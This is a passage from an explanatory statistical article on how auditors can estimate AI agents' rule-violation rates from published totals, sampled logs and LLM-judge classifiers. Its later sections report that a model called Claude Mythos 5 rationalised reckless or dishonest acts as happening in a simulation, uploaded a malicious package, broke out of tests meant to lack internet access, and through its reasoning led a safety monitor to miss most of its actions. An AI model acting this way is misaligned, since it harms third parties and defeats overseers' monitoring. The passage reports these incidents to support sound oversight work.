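Violations may also be too rare for the parabola to be a good approximation, even with many runs. Suppose two developers have the same true violation rate, but one finds one violation in 1,000 runs and the other finds five. Adding up the counts gives six violations in 2,000 runs, or 0.30%. If the auditor instead weights the two rates by their standard errors, the result is 0.17%, because the rate from the developer with fewer violations has the smaller standard error and gets about five times the weight. The auditor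 can avoid this problem by using the counts. Chen, Liu and colleagues also found, in *Relative efficiency of using summary versus individual data in random-effects meta-analysis*, that when the effect varies between studies, summaries match raw records in large samples but can lose appreciable precision in small ones.

Slud and colleagues compared combining summaries with pooling patient records, using a lung cancer trial with 570 patients in 18 hospital groups, the smallest of which had 17 patients. Combining the groups' separate estimates suggested that the new treatment lengthened survival by 19%. Pooling the records gave 31%, or 34% when the analysis allowed the effect to vary between groups. The standard error of the 34% estimate was nearly double that of the combined estimate. The groups' own estimates ranged from 24% shorter survival to almost twice as long, so the assumption that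 the treatment had the same effect in every group was doubtful.

Larger comparisons are more reassuring. In *Comparison of aggregate and individual participant data approaches to meta-analysis*, hazard ratios (the hazard with a treatment divided by the hazard without it) from published summaries were on average 0.97 times those from patients' records. In a single analysis, though, the ratio from summaries could be about 14% lower or 10% higher. The summaries also tended to cover fewer of the eligible trials, so the loss of detail may explain only part of the difference.

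### Rebuilding records from a published curve

A graph can contain much more information than the numbers in the text beside it. *Enhanced secondary analysis of survival data* (Guyot, Ades and colleagues, 2012) presents a way to reconstruct individual patients' survival times from a published Kaplan–Meier curve. This works because every step down in the curve marks the time of at least one event.

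The analyst clicks along the curve in software that reads off the coordinates. If n patients were at risk just before the curve fell from S₁ to S₂, the number of events was n × (1 − S₂/S₁). But n also falls when patients leave the study without an event, which does not lower the curve. Articles often list below the graph how many patients were still at risk at four or five time points, and the method uses these numbers to work out how many left.

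In one cancer trial, 213 patients started a treatment, and after ten months 122 were still at risk and the curve stood at 60.8%. If nobody had left, about 130 patients (213 × 0.608) would have remained, so the first guess is that eight left. The algorithm spreads these evenly over the ten months, recalculates the events at each step, and compares the number at risk it gets with 122. It then corrects the guess and repeats until the numbers match.

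To test the method, three people each reconstructed six pairs of published curves twice. Guyot and colleagues compared the results with the figures in the original articles, with and without some of the additional information.

| Information used with the curve | Average error in survival probability | Typical error in hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers at risk and total events | 0.27 points | 1.7% |
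| Total events only | 0.28 points | 3.7% |
| Numbers at risk only | 0.36 points | 2.8% |
| Neither | 0.33 points | 22% |

Survival probabilities were accurate in every case because the analyst reads them directly off the curve. The hazard ratio is in effect an average over the whole period, with weights that depend on how many patients were at risk at each time. With neither kind of additional information, the method has to assume that nobody left early, and the upper confidence limit for the error in the hazard ratio was a factor of 4.7.

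If an AI developer published a curve of the share of runs still without a violation, with the numbers at risk below it, an auditor could recover approximate violation times without seeing what any customer typed. But the reconstructed records would not show task length or internet access unless the developer published a separate curve for each group. Guyot and colleagues warn that ignoring a feature that affects survival tends to make a treatment effect look smaller than it is, even if the treatment groups are balanced on that feature. Like the Kaplan–Meier estimate, the method assumes that runs drop out of observation for reasons unrelated to the outcome. It also assumes that they drop out at a constant rate between the published times.

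### A rate that rises while the system improves

A single overall rate gives much less detail than a curve. Suppose the invented developer improves its agents, so the violation rate falls by a tenth for both short and long runs, but customers also start giving the agents more long tasks.

| Kind of run | Runs, this quarter | Violation rate | Runs, next quarter | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
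| Short | 900,000 | 1% | 700,000 | 0.9% |
| Long | 100,000 | 20% | 300,000 | 18% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 2.9% | 1,000,000 | 6.0% |

The overall rate more than doubles, from 29,000 violations per million runs to 60,300 (6.0%), although the agents have become safer on both kinds of task. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Both overall rates are correct, and 6.0% is the right figure for how much harm the agents caused in the later quarter. It is misleading only as a measure of whether the agents have improved.

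To measure how much of the change is due to the agents, the auditor can apply next quarter's rates to this quarter's mix of tasks, which gives 0.9 × 0.9% + 0.1 × 18% = 2.6%. The drop from 2.9% to 2.6% is due to the agents, and the rest of the change is due to the mix. This calculation requires separate rates for short and long runs.

The same effect can hide worsening behavior. If the violation rates rose to 1.1% for short runs and 22% for long runs, while long runs fell to a twentieth of the total, the overall rate would drop to 2.1%. A developer could report that drop without saying anything false.

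### Inferring individual behaviour from group totals

An auditor who knows the mix of tasks in both quarters, but only the overall violation rates, might try to work out the separate rates. If the rates for short and long runs had stayed the same, there would be two equations with two unknowns:

0.9 × short + 0.1 × long = 2.9%

0.7 × short + 0.3 × long = 6.03%

Solving the equations gives a rate of about 1.3% for short runs and 17.0% for long ones, but in both quarters the true short rate was at most 1% and the true long rate was at least 18%. The solution fits the totals exactly, so the auditor couldn't tell from them that the rates had changed. Without assuming constant rates, the auditor could conclude from next quarter's total only that the long rate was between 0% and 20.1%, since there were 60,300 violations and 300,000 long runs.

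The sociologist W. S. Robinson made this problem famous in 1950 with US census data. Immigrants were less likely to be literate than native-born people, yet states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, because immigrants tended to settle in states where native-born people were more literate. Inferring from the state figures that immigrants were more literate would be an error now known as the ecological fallacy.

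An auditor who compares customers could make the same mistake. Suppose one customer gives its agents internet access in 20% of runs, and another does so in 80%. Access triples the violation rate for both, from 3% to 9% for the first customer, whose tasks are riskier, and from 1% to 3% for the second. The overall rates are 4.2% and 2.6%, so internet access appears to make agents safer.

Group totals also provide very few data points. *Individual patient data meta-analysis of acupuncture for chronic pain* gives the example of four trials with 250 patients each. A researcher studying whether age affects the outcome would have 1,000 data points with the patients' records, but only four with each trial's average age and average result. Adding patients to each trial would make the averages more precise without increasing the number of data points.

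The developer can prevent these errors without releasing any logs by publishing counts for every combination of the relevant features. Task length (short or long), internet access (on or off) and customer (first or second) make eight combinations, and readers could see from the number of runs and violations in each that access triples the rate. But each additional yes/no feature doubles the size of the table. With 20 features there are over a million combinations, which exceeds the developer's number of runs, and many of the counts would describe a single run.

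## How are published totals combined with a small sample of raw logs?

A developer could publish totals for one or two features and let an auditor read a small random sample of logs, since it cannot publish useful counts for every combination of 20 features. The sample shows all 20 features for a few runs, and the totals add counts of one or two of them across every run. Medical researchers often have the same two kinds of data, such as a registry with basic facts about millions of patients and a detailed study of a thousand, so biostatisticians have developed many of the methods for combining them.

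### Reweighting 1,000 logs

Suppose the invented developer draws 1,000 of its million logs at random for the auditor, who finds 90 long runs with 18 violations and 910 short runs with nine. The simple estimate of the overall violation rate is 27/1,000, or 2.7%. The developer also states that 10% of all its runs are long. By chance the sample has slightly too few long runs, which the auditor can correct by reweighting:

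0.1 × 18/90 + 0.9 × 9/910 = 2.9%.

The gain in precision is small. The variance of the simple estimate has two parts, one from chance differences in how many runs of each kind break a rule, and one from chance differences in how many long runs the sample contains:

(0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.99)/1,000 + (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.19²)/1,000.

Knowing the mix removes only the second part, which is about 12% of the total in large samples. The standard error falls from 0.53 to 0.50 percentage points, about as much as it would if the auditor read another 130 logs.

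Knowing the mix doesn't improve the separate estimates for long and short runs, which are still 18/90 and 9/910. Huang and colleagues show more generally that when two populations differ only in their mix of features, overall averages of those features add nothing to what can be learned from the raw records about how the outcome depends on the features. The developer's overall violation rate is more useful for estimating that dependence, but it takes more work to include.

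### Turning a published model into a constraint

*Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Model Calibration Using Summary-Level Information* (Chatterjee, Chen and colleagues, 2016) gives a general method. The auditor has a full model, which predicts the chance of a violation from every feature of interest in the logs, such as task length and internet access. The developer has fitted a reduced model, which leaves out some of those features, and publishes its parameters but not the data. The simplest reduced model is the coin model, which has no features and one parameter, the overall rate of 2.9%.

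The coin model is wrong for this developer, because long runs break rules 20 times as often as short ones. But the chances of a violation still average 2.9% over all the runs, and a correct full model has to reproduce that average. If p is the chance that the full model gives to a run, the auditor can require that

average of (p − 0.029) = 0.

A richer reduced model works the same way. Suppose the developer fits a logistic curve to task length. Let g be the chance of a violation according to that curve, and let Y be 1 for a run with a violation and 0 for a clean one. Maximum likelihood picks the curve for which

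average of (Y − g) = 0 and average of (Y − g) × ln(task length) = 0.

The best-fitting curve satisfies these two equations even if the true relationship is not logistic. The auditor then replaces Y with p, since p is the average of Y among runs with the same features, and gets two constraints on the full model. Each published parameter gives one constraint, however many values the features can take. Older methods required sorting the features into a limited number of groups.

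The full model must be correct. The auditor can check it against the sample, but if the published figures describe other runs, the auditor can't check it on those runs. Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which arises because the outside source lacks the extra features.

### Maximising the likelihood under the constraint

The constraint is an average over all the developer's runs, and the auditor doesn't know how features are distributed among them. The auditor therefore gives log i an unknown weight δᵢ, as in Owen's empirical likelihood. Each log contributes δᵢ times the probability of its outcome under the full model, whose parameters are β, and the likelihood is the product of these terms over the N logs. The auditor maximises it over β and the weights together, subject to the weights adding up to 1 and the weighted average of uᵢ being zero, where uᵢ is the expression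 inside the constraint, such as pᵢ − 0.029.

Lagrange multipliers turn this into a problem without constraints. The auditor multiplies each constraint by an unknown number, adds the results to the log-likelihood and sets every slope to zero. For the weight of log i this gives

1/δᵢ + λuᵢ + φ = 0.

Multiplying by δᵢ and adding up over all the logs makes the first terms sum to N. The second terms cancel because of the constraint, and the third sum to φ, so φ = −N. After dividing λ by N, the weights are

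δᵢ = 1/(N × (1 − λuᵢ)).

Substituting them into the log-likelihood leaves, apart from a constant,

sum of ln(probability of outcome i given its features; β) − sum of ln(1 − λuᵢ).

Chatterjee and colleagues call this a pseudo-log-likelihood. The first sum is the ordinary log-likelihood of the logs, and the second brings in the published figures. There is now one λ for each published parameter instead of a separate unknown for every log. The auditor looks for the β and λ at which all the slopes are zero. In every case Chatterjee and colleagues tried, a standard algorithm found them in at most ten steps.

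For the auditor's 1,000 logs and the published rate of 2.9%, λ is 0.071. Each long log's weight rises by 1.3% and each short log's falls by 0.13%. The estimated violation rate rises from 20.0% to 21.2% for long runs and from 0.99% to 1.06% for short ones. In this sample, both estimates move away from the true rates of 20% and 1% because the sample had too few long runs, rather than too few violations among runs of each kind. If the auditor also uses the stated share of long runs, the estimates are 20.1% and 0.99%.

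On average, though, the published rate helps a great deal. In large samples the variance of the estimates is

[B⁻¹ − B⁻¹C(L + CᵀB⁻¹C)⁻¹CᵀB⁻¹]/N,

where B is the information about β in one log, C measures how fast the average of u changes with β, and L is the average of u². The logs alone would give B⁻¹/N. The part after the minus sign can't be negative, so a true constraint never makes the estimates less precise in large samples. For the long-run rate, B⁻¹ is 0.2 × 0.8/0.1 = 1.6, the matching entry of B⁻¹C is 0.16, and the expression in round brackets is 0.0282. The variance therefore falls from 1.6/N to (1.6 − 0.16²/0.0282)/N = 0.69/N, a reduction of 57%.

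| Exact figures published | Standard error, long-run rate | Standard error, short-run rate | Standard error, overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 points | 0.33 points | 0.53 points |
| Share of long runs | 4.0 points | 0.33 points | 0.50 points |
| Overall violation rate | 2.6 points | 0.27 points | 0 |
| Both | 2.4 points | 0.27 points | 0 |

The overall rate can also correct estimates from a deliberately unrepresentative sample. In the earlier sample of 1,000 logs with violations and 1,000 without, about 690 of the first group and 82 of the second came from long runs. If the auditor knows that 2.9% of all runs have violations, they can give the two groups total weights of 2.9% and 97.1%. The estimated violation rate among long runs is then 690 × 0.029 divided by (690 × 0.029 + 82 × 0.971), or 20%, compared with 89% from the raw counts. Chatterjee and colleagues derive a second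 pseudo-log-likelihood for samples of this kind.

### Gains in simulations and in a cancer study

Chatterjee and colleagues tested the method on simulated samples of 1,000 records, about 20% of which had the outcome. In two of the three settings, the full model contained two features, X and Z, and their interaction, which lets the effect of one depend on the other. In the third, the full model contained only Z, and the outside model used X as a noisy substitute for Z. The outside model was fitted to a very large data set but was wrong in every setting.

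| Outside model | Coefficient in full model | Standard error, records only | Standard error, with outside model |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Z, no interaction | X | 0.097 | 0.020 |
| X and Z, no interaction | Interaction | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| X only | X | 0.097 | 0.039 |
| X only | Z | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| A noisy substitute for Z | Z | 0.090 | 0.040 |

The outside model made estimates more precise for the features it included, even in crude form, and hardly changed the rest. So a developer's published curve of violations against task length would hardly help an auditor estimate the effect of internet access. In the last setting, an older calibration method from survey statistics reduced the standard error only to 0.085.

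Chatterjee and colleagues also applied the method to breast cancer risk. Their detailed study had 1,217 women with the disease and 1,610 without, and included breast tissue density, a strong risk factor. The outside model came from a consortium with 12,802 cases and 14,296 controls. It left out density and included only whether a woman had a family history of the disease, not how many close relatives had been affected. Adding the outside model reduced the standard error of the coefficient for number of affected relatives from 0.090 to 0.033, but it also reduced the coefficient itself from 0.65 to 0.30. The estimate for tissue density barely changed.

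A change that large is hard to explain by chance. When Chatterjee and colleagues fitted the same simple model to both sources, family history doubled the odds of cancer in the detailed study but raised them by only 42% in the consortium. They thought the two populations might really differ. They suggested the combined model could apply more widely, but said it would need validation first. Until then, the smaller standard error is weak evidence that the estimate is better.

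### When the two sources describe different runs

The constraint is valid only if the published figures and the logs cover the same population of runs. Suppose the developer states that 30% of its runs are long, perhaps because it measured their share of computing time instead of counting them. The reweighted estimate becomes 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 0.99% = 6.7%, more than twice the true rate. The auditor could detect the mismatch from the sample. If 30% of runs were long, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 300 of them, with a standard deviation of about 14.5, but the auditor found 90.

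This check depends on random sampling. If the auditor had run 1,000 tests of its own, the number of long ones would depend on which tasks it chose, so that number could not contradict a stated share of 30%.

The detailed sample and the outside population can differ in ways that no single average shows. In another simulation by Chatterjee and colleagues, X and Z had a correlation of 0.3 in the sample and 0.1 in the outside population, while the outcome depended on them in the same way in both. Using the outside model biased the estimated coefficient of X from 0.40 to about 0.31. The typical error was about the same as without the outside model, but the 95% intervals became so narrow that they contained the true value only 42% of the time.

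In that simulation, averaging the constraint over a sample of 1,000 records from the outside population, instead of over the detailed sample, raised the coverage to 93%. These records listed only X and Z, without outcomes. A developer could supply a similar list with the length and internet access of 1,000 random runs, which would not reveal what customers typed. Without such a list, the auditor can try a range of plausible distributions and see how much the answer changes.

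An auditor who has run its own tests may want to estimate the violation rate among the developer's customers. Sheng, Sun and Huang (2026), in *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift*, study this problem when the analyst has raw records from one population but only feature averages from the other. They assume covariate shift, meaning that the mix of features differs but a run with given features has the same chance of a violation in both populations. One of their methods, entropy balancing, weights the records to match the published averages while keeping the weights as close to equal as possible. In large samples, it gives the right answer if either the violation rate or the logarithm of w is a linear function of the published features, where w is how common a kind of run is among customers relative to the tests.

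Both conditions can fail when the published figures are sparse. Suppose half the auditor's tests are long and, independently, half have internet access. The violation rate is 21% for long runs with access and 1% for all others, so the auditor's average is 6%. The developer states that half its customers' runs are long and half have access. These shares match the tests, so entropy balancing leaves the weights equal and the estimate at 6%. But if 40% of customers' runs are long and have access, the true rate is 9%. Given only the two shares, the true rate could be anything from 1% to 11%, and more tests would not narrow that range.

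Sheng and colleagues offer a second method, in which the analyst chooses the formula for how the populations differ and can include an interaction. In their simulations with an interaction, the bias of entropy balancing did not shrink as the samples grew. With the right formula, the second method's intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. But this method requires more published figures. A formula with length, access and their interaction requires at least three averages, and the auditor needs a fourth to test whether the formula fits. The developer could more simply publish the number of runs in each of the four combinations of length and access.

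Two populations can also differ in how often an outcome occurs, even when runs with the same outcome look alike in both. Huang and colleagues extend the constrained likelihood to this case, known as prior probability shift. They combined 1,565 house sales in Osaka from 2019 with averages from 2,506 sales in 2018, allowing for a change in the distribution of prices. Adding the average features of all houses, or the overall average price, improved precision by at most 1%. Adding the average features of houses in each quarter of the price range improved it about as much as having 19% to 27% more sales records would.

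For runs that were stopped early, the published figure might be the share of runs still without a violation after three hours. *Integration of Summary Information from External Studies for Semiparametric Models* (Zang, Chan and Gao, 2023) shows how to use such a figure in a Cox model, where it constrains the unspecified baseline hazard. The method updates the estimate from the raw records in a single step. Ma and colleagues use the accelerated failure time model and let the hazard behind the published figure be ρ times the hazard behind the raw records. A published share of 90% then corresponds to 0.9^(1/ρ) among the auditor's runs, or 81% if ρ is one half. Estimating ρ uses up one published figure, so the developer has to publish at least two.

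### When the published figure is itself an estimate

A developer that counts all its runs knows the share of long ones exactly. If it classified only 500 runs, its 10% has a standard error of 1.3 points, and an auditor who treats the figure as exact can end up worse off. The auditor's correction can be written as

new estimate = own estimate − k × (own share of long runs − stated share).

If the stated share is exact, k is 0.19, the gap between the two violation rates, and the adjusted estimate is 2.7% − 0.19 × (9% − 10%) = 2.9%. If the share comes from 500 runs, using a k of 0.19 adds enough of the developer's sampling error to make the variance about 12% higher than if the auditor had ignored the share. At that k, the two variances are equal when the developer's sample is as large as the auditor's.

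Hu and colleagues derive the best choice of k for a wide class of semi-parametric problems. For one published figure, k is the covariance between the auditor's estimate and the auditor's own version of that figure, divided by the sum of the variances of the auditor's version and the published one. Here k is a third of 0.19, and the new estimate is 2.76%, with a variance 4% lower than without the share. This choice of k can't increase the variance in large samples, but it requires the developer to publish a standard error with the figure. If the auditor has to guess the standard error, the estimate is still right in large samples but may not be more precise than one made without the share.

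In one of their simulations, an analyst with 500 raw records estimated a treatment effect with a typical error of 0.125. Adding a summary of 200 outside records raised the error to 0.191 when the analyst treated the summary as exact, but lowered it to 0.109 when the analyst allowed for the summary's uncertainty. When the summary came from 2,000 records, both methods roughly halved the error.

### Deciding whether to use the figure

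One precaution is to use the published figure only if it agrees with the sample. This catches large errors, such as a stated share of 30%, but can miss smaller ones. Suppose the developer states 12% when the true share is 10%. With 1,000 random logs, a test at the 5% significance level would detect the error only about half the time.

| What the auditor does with the false 12% | Typical error in the overall violation rate |
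|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.53 points |
| Tests it first and uses it if it passes | About 0.6 points |
| Always uses it | 0.68 points |

Wang and Lin (2026), in *Divide-and-shrink*, proved for a simple model with normally distributed errors that, whatever the threshold, testing first does worse than ignoring the outside figure for some differences between the populations. This happens when the difference is moderate, large enough to cause bias but too small to detect reliably.

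Penalised versions of the constrained likelihood, such as Zhai and Han's from 2022, try to identify the published figures that conflict with the raw records and exclude them while fitting the model. Hu and colleagues instead give each published figure a weight that falls smoothly to zero as its disagreement with the raw records grows. They tested this with an outside source that had measured one of two features badly. When they used both of its figures in full, the 95% intervals essentially never contained the true values. With the adaptive weights, the intervals contained them about 95% of the time.

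Moderate differences can still make these methods' intervals unreliable. In a version where the outside measurement was only slightly noisy, the adaptive estimate of one effect had a smaller typical error than the raw records alone, but its 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Hu and colleagues therefore recalculate the interval for many plausible sizes of the disagreement and use the most cautious limits. An auditor who reports a range as well as a best estimate should do the same.

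Wang and Lin instead split the estimate from the raw records into the combined estimate and a correction, which in the auditor's case are 2.89% and −0.19 points. Testing first keeps all of the correction or none of it, whereas their method shrinks both parts towards zero by amounts that depend on the data. If the errors are normally distributed, this is never worse on average than ignoring the outside figures, however the populations differ. The guarantee applies to the total squared error over all the quantities estimated, so any single estimate can be worse. The formula shrinks nothing unless there are at least three quantities, so for a single overall violation rate it returns the auditor's own 2.7%, but it could help an auditor who wants separate rates for 20 kinds of task.

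The auditor also has to decide which runs the estimate should describe. *Data-Adaptive Integration with External Summary Data for Outcome Mean Estimation* (2025) targets the population that the raw records come from, because a simple average gives too little information about the outside population. An auditor with its own test runs would therefore use the developer's figures to estimate more precisely how the agents behave in those tests. A customer would probably care more about the developer's ordinary runs, but estimating behavior in those runs requires Sheng and colleagues' stronger assumptions.

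### With no raw logs at all

Published figures can replace the logs if they are sufficient statistics for the auditor's model, such as counts for every kind of run. Less complete figures constrain the auditor's estimates but don't provide a likelihood to maximise. Suppose the developer publishes only the overall violation rate, 2.9%, and the share of runs that are long, 10%. The violation rate for long runs could be anything from 0% to 29%. If the auditor also has 1,000 randomly sampled logs, it can estimate that rate at 20.1%, with a standard error of 2.4 points.

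An auditor without logs also cannot detect a false figure. If the developer stated that 30% of its runs were long, the auditor would conclude that the rate for long runs was at most 2.9/30, or 9.7%, which is less than half the true rate.

The published figures can't be used to estimate the effect of a feature they leave out. The 2.9% and the 10% are equally compatible with internet access tripling the risk of a violation and with its having no effect. Even if a developer published its whole curve of violations against task length, the auditor would need logs, or test runs of its own, to begin estimating the effect of internet access.

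## How wrong is a total when a classifier does the counting?

The calculations so far have assumed that someone counted the violations correctly. Nobody can read a million logs, so developers usually leave the counting to a classifier, a program that either flags a log as a violation or passes it as clean. In 2026 the classifier is often a language model given written instructions, called an LLM judge. Its sensitivity is the share of true violations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean logs that it passes.

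### From the flagged rate to the true rate

Suppose the invented developer's classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%.

| Kind of run | Runs | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 29,000 | 23,200 | 5,800 |
| Clean | 971,000 | 19,420 | 951,580 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 42,620 | 957,380 |

The developer would report a violation rate of 4.3%, about one and a half times the true 2.9%. The classifier misses a fifth of the violations, but it also wrongly flags 2% of clean runs, and clean runs are so common that these false flags outnumber the missed violations. Only 54% of the flagged runs are violations.

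An auditor who knows the two error rates can undo the distortion. Let θ be the true rate and p the flagged rate. Every flagged run is either a violation that the classifier caught or a clean run that it flagged by mistake, so

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. For the developer, the correction gives (0.04262 − 0.02)/0.78, or 2.9%. The denominator, 0.78, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags violations and clean runs at the same rate, in which case no correction is possible.

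The corrected figure depends heavily on the error rates that the auditor assumes:

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98% | 2.9% |
| 70% | 98% | 3.3% |
| 90% | 98% | 2.6% |
| 80% | 99% | 4.1% |
| 80% | 97% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 95% | −1.0% |

A one-point error in specificity distorts the total more here than a ten-point error in sensitivity, because there are 33 clean runs for every violation. Errors in specificity matter even more when the behaviour is rarer. Anthropic used a classifier to look for training episodes in which Claude Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and put the share at about 0.025%. A classifier that wrongly flagged one clean episode in 4,000 would produce the same figure even if there were no such episodes.

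The flagged rate alone therefore does not determine the true rate, because it gives one equation with three unknowns. The developer's 4.3% would also result from no violations and a specificity of 95.7%, or from a true rate of 9.5%, a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 99.5%. Another million runs would not show which explanation is right. If the auditor assumes that sensitivity is between 70% and 90% and specificity between 97% and 99%, the true rate could be between 1.5% and 4.7%.

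### Checking a random subset by hand

The auditor can get the missing information by reading some of the logs. Suppose a random 1,000 of the million logs go to the auditor (it matters who draws them), who reads each one without making mistakes and finds the following:

| Classifier's label | Violations | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 22 | 18 |
| Passed | 6 | 954 |

Ignoring the classifier, the auditor would estimate a violation rate of 28/1,000, or 2.8%. Maximum likelihood also uses the classifier's labels for the other 999,000 logs. A log that the auditor has read contributes

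P(label) × P(outcome | label),

while an unread log contributes only P(label). This is the missing-data problem again. *Optimal Two-Phase Sampling Designs for Generalized Raking Estimators* treats measurement error as a special case of it, with the error-free value missing for every record that nobody has checked. Here the true outcomes are missing at random, since chance decided which logs the auditor would read. The likelihood splits into two factors, so the share of flagged runs comes from all million logs and the violation rate for each label comes from the 1,000:

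0.04262 × 22/40 + 0.95738 × 6/960 = 2.9%.

The auditor doesn't need a simple random sample and can read a larger share of the flagged logs than of the passed ones, as long as they choose at random within each group. This is a form of two-phase sampling, in which the analyst uses an easy measurement on every record to decide which records to measure exactly. *Choosing good subsamples for regression modelling* (2022) traces the method back to a 1938 paper by Neyman. For this classifier, the best use of 1,000 readings is about 220 flagged logs and 780 passed ones. Most of the readings go to passed logs because there are 957,380 of them, so even a low violation rate there adds up to thousands of missed violations.

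If the auditor read only the flagged logs, where most of the violations are, they would learn that at least 2.3% of all runs were violations but nothing about the unflagged runs.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, a newer method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives a similar answer without modelling how the classifier makes mistakes. The auditor starts from the classifier's total and subtracts its average error in the checked sample. The classifier flagged 40 of the 1,000 checked logs and the auditor found 28 violations, so the classifier overcounts by 1.2 percentage points and the estimate is 4.26% − 1.2%, or 3.1%. The same arithmetic works if the classifier gives a score instead of a yes or no.

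A refinement called PPI++ lets the auditor decide how much to rely on the classifier:

estimate = 2.8% + λ × (4.26% − 4.0%).

The 2.8% is the auditor's estimate, and the brackets contain the difference between the flagged rates in all runs and in the sample. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, while setting it to 0 leaves out the classifier. The standard error is smallest here when λ is about 0.54, which gives an estimate of 2.9%, the same as maximum likelihood.

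That agreement is no accident. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that for yes/no outcomes the two methods are equally precise in large samples and that no well-behaved method can beat them without further assumptions. Ordinary prediction-powered inference is less precise, and the Rogan–Gladen correction is the least precise of all when the auditor has to estimate the classifier's error rates from the same sample. For the invented developer the standard errors are:

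| What the auditor does with 1,000 readings | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Applies the Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.62 points |
| Ignores the classifier | 0.53 points |
| Uses ordinary prediction-powered inference | 0.50 points |
| Uses PPI++ or maximum likelihood | 0.40 points |
| Uses maximum likelihood, reading 220 flagged and 780 passed logs | 0.30 points |

The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse than discarding the classifier's labels. Lee and colleagues found the same for seven language models that judged answers on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two AI models' answers. For all seven, using the same number of human judgments to answer the question directly would have given a more precise estimate than using them to correct the model's verdicts. On an easier benchmark, correcting the verdicts gave the more precise estimate for one judge.

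Chen and colleagues tested the methods on votes from the same site. They hid 90% of the votes, had two language models judge every pair of answers, and estimated the true share of votes that went to Claude Opus 4 against each of three rivals. Without correction, the 90% intervals almost never contained the true share in three of the six combinations of judge and rival. The PPI++ and maximum likelihood intervals contained it close to 90% of the time in all six, and were 27 to 30 points wide. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, too wide to be of much use.

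### Reusing an old check

The choice of method also depends on where the checked logs come from. Prediction-powered inference and the two-phase estimate above require checked logs from the same population of runs as the total. The Rogan–Gladen correction requires only that the classifier's sensitivity and specificity be the same in the checked logs as in the runs being counted, so it can still work if the violation rate differs between them.

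Suppose the developer publishes next quarter's flagged rate but nobody checks any new logs. The true rate has risen to 6.0% because customers are giving the agents more long tasks, and the classifier flags 6.7% of runs. If the auditor reuses this quarter's check, and its results happened to be exactly right, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives 6.0%. Ordinary prediction-powered inference gives 5.3% because it subtracts the old overcount. The two-phase estimate is 4.2% because it uses the old share of flagged runs that were violations, 54%, although the share is now 72%. Lee and colleagues, whose simulations show the same pattern, prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction for this reason.

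But a classifier's error rates may change along with the tasks, because long logs offer more chances for a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of clean short runs and 13% of clean long ones, its specificity this quarter is still 98%. Next quarter it would flag 8.7% of runs, and the corrected figure would be 8.6%, when the true rate is 6.0%. Reporting error rates separately for short and long runs would prevent this mistake, as would checking the classifier on a fresh sample of logs.

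Comparisons between AI models are particularly vulnerable to classifier errors. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had a language model judge the answers of two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology questions with an answer key. By that key, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The judge was poor at assessing Qwen's answers (J was 0.38) and almost useless for Gemma's (0.09).

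| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate checked samples | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Sharing the error rates made an already wrong conclusion worse. PPI++ got the direction right, but its interval did not contain the true value. On mathematics questions, where the two models were practically tied, the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind with an interval that excluded zero, even though the judge's J did not differ significantly between the models. Finding no significant difference in error rates is therefore not enough to justify sharing them. Fiedler recommends that anyone who publishes a corrected rate also publish the estimated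 sensitivity and specificity, with intervals, and say whether they used one check for several models.

An auditor comparing this year's agents with last year's should take that advice, because an agent's own writing can affect the classifier. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the log in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, the monitor flagged around 1% of the model's actions. The model's reasoning had led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated, and the monitor flagged about half of the actions once the chain of thought was removed. The same monitor flagged about half of the actions in another model's attack with the chain of thought left in, so a single figure for its sensitivity would mean little.

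Anthropic used language models as graders for much of its analysis of the break-ins and could not check all of their outputs by hand. It urged more caution about absolute rates from one classifier than about comparisons between conditions. This advice is reasonable when the conditions are edited versions of one transcript, but much less safe when they are different models, as the biology example shows.

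### When other parts of the record are wrong

An auditor estimating how much internet access raises the risk of a violation needs to know which runs had access, and the records can be wrong about that too. All of the break-ins that Anthropic reported happened in tests that were supposed to have no internet access.

A group of biostatisticians that includes Ran Tao, Sarah Lotspeich and Bryan Shepherd has developed semi-parametric methods for records like these, mostly for medical databases that researchers can check against patients' charts. Let Y be the outcome, X the true internet access, X* the recorded access and Z the other features, such as task length. In the likelihood in *Overcoming data challenges through enriched validation and targeted sampling*, a checked record contributes

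P(Y | X, Z; β) × P(X | X*, Z).

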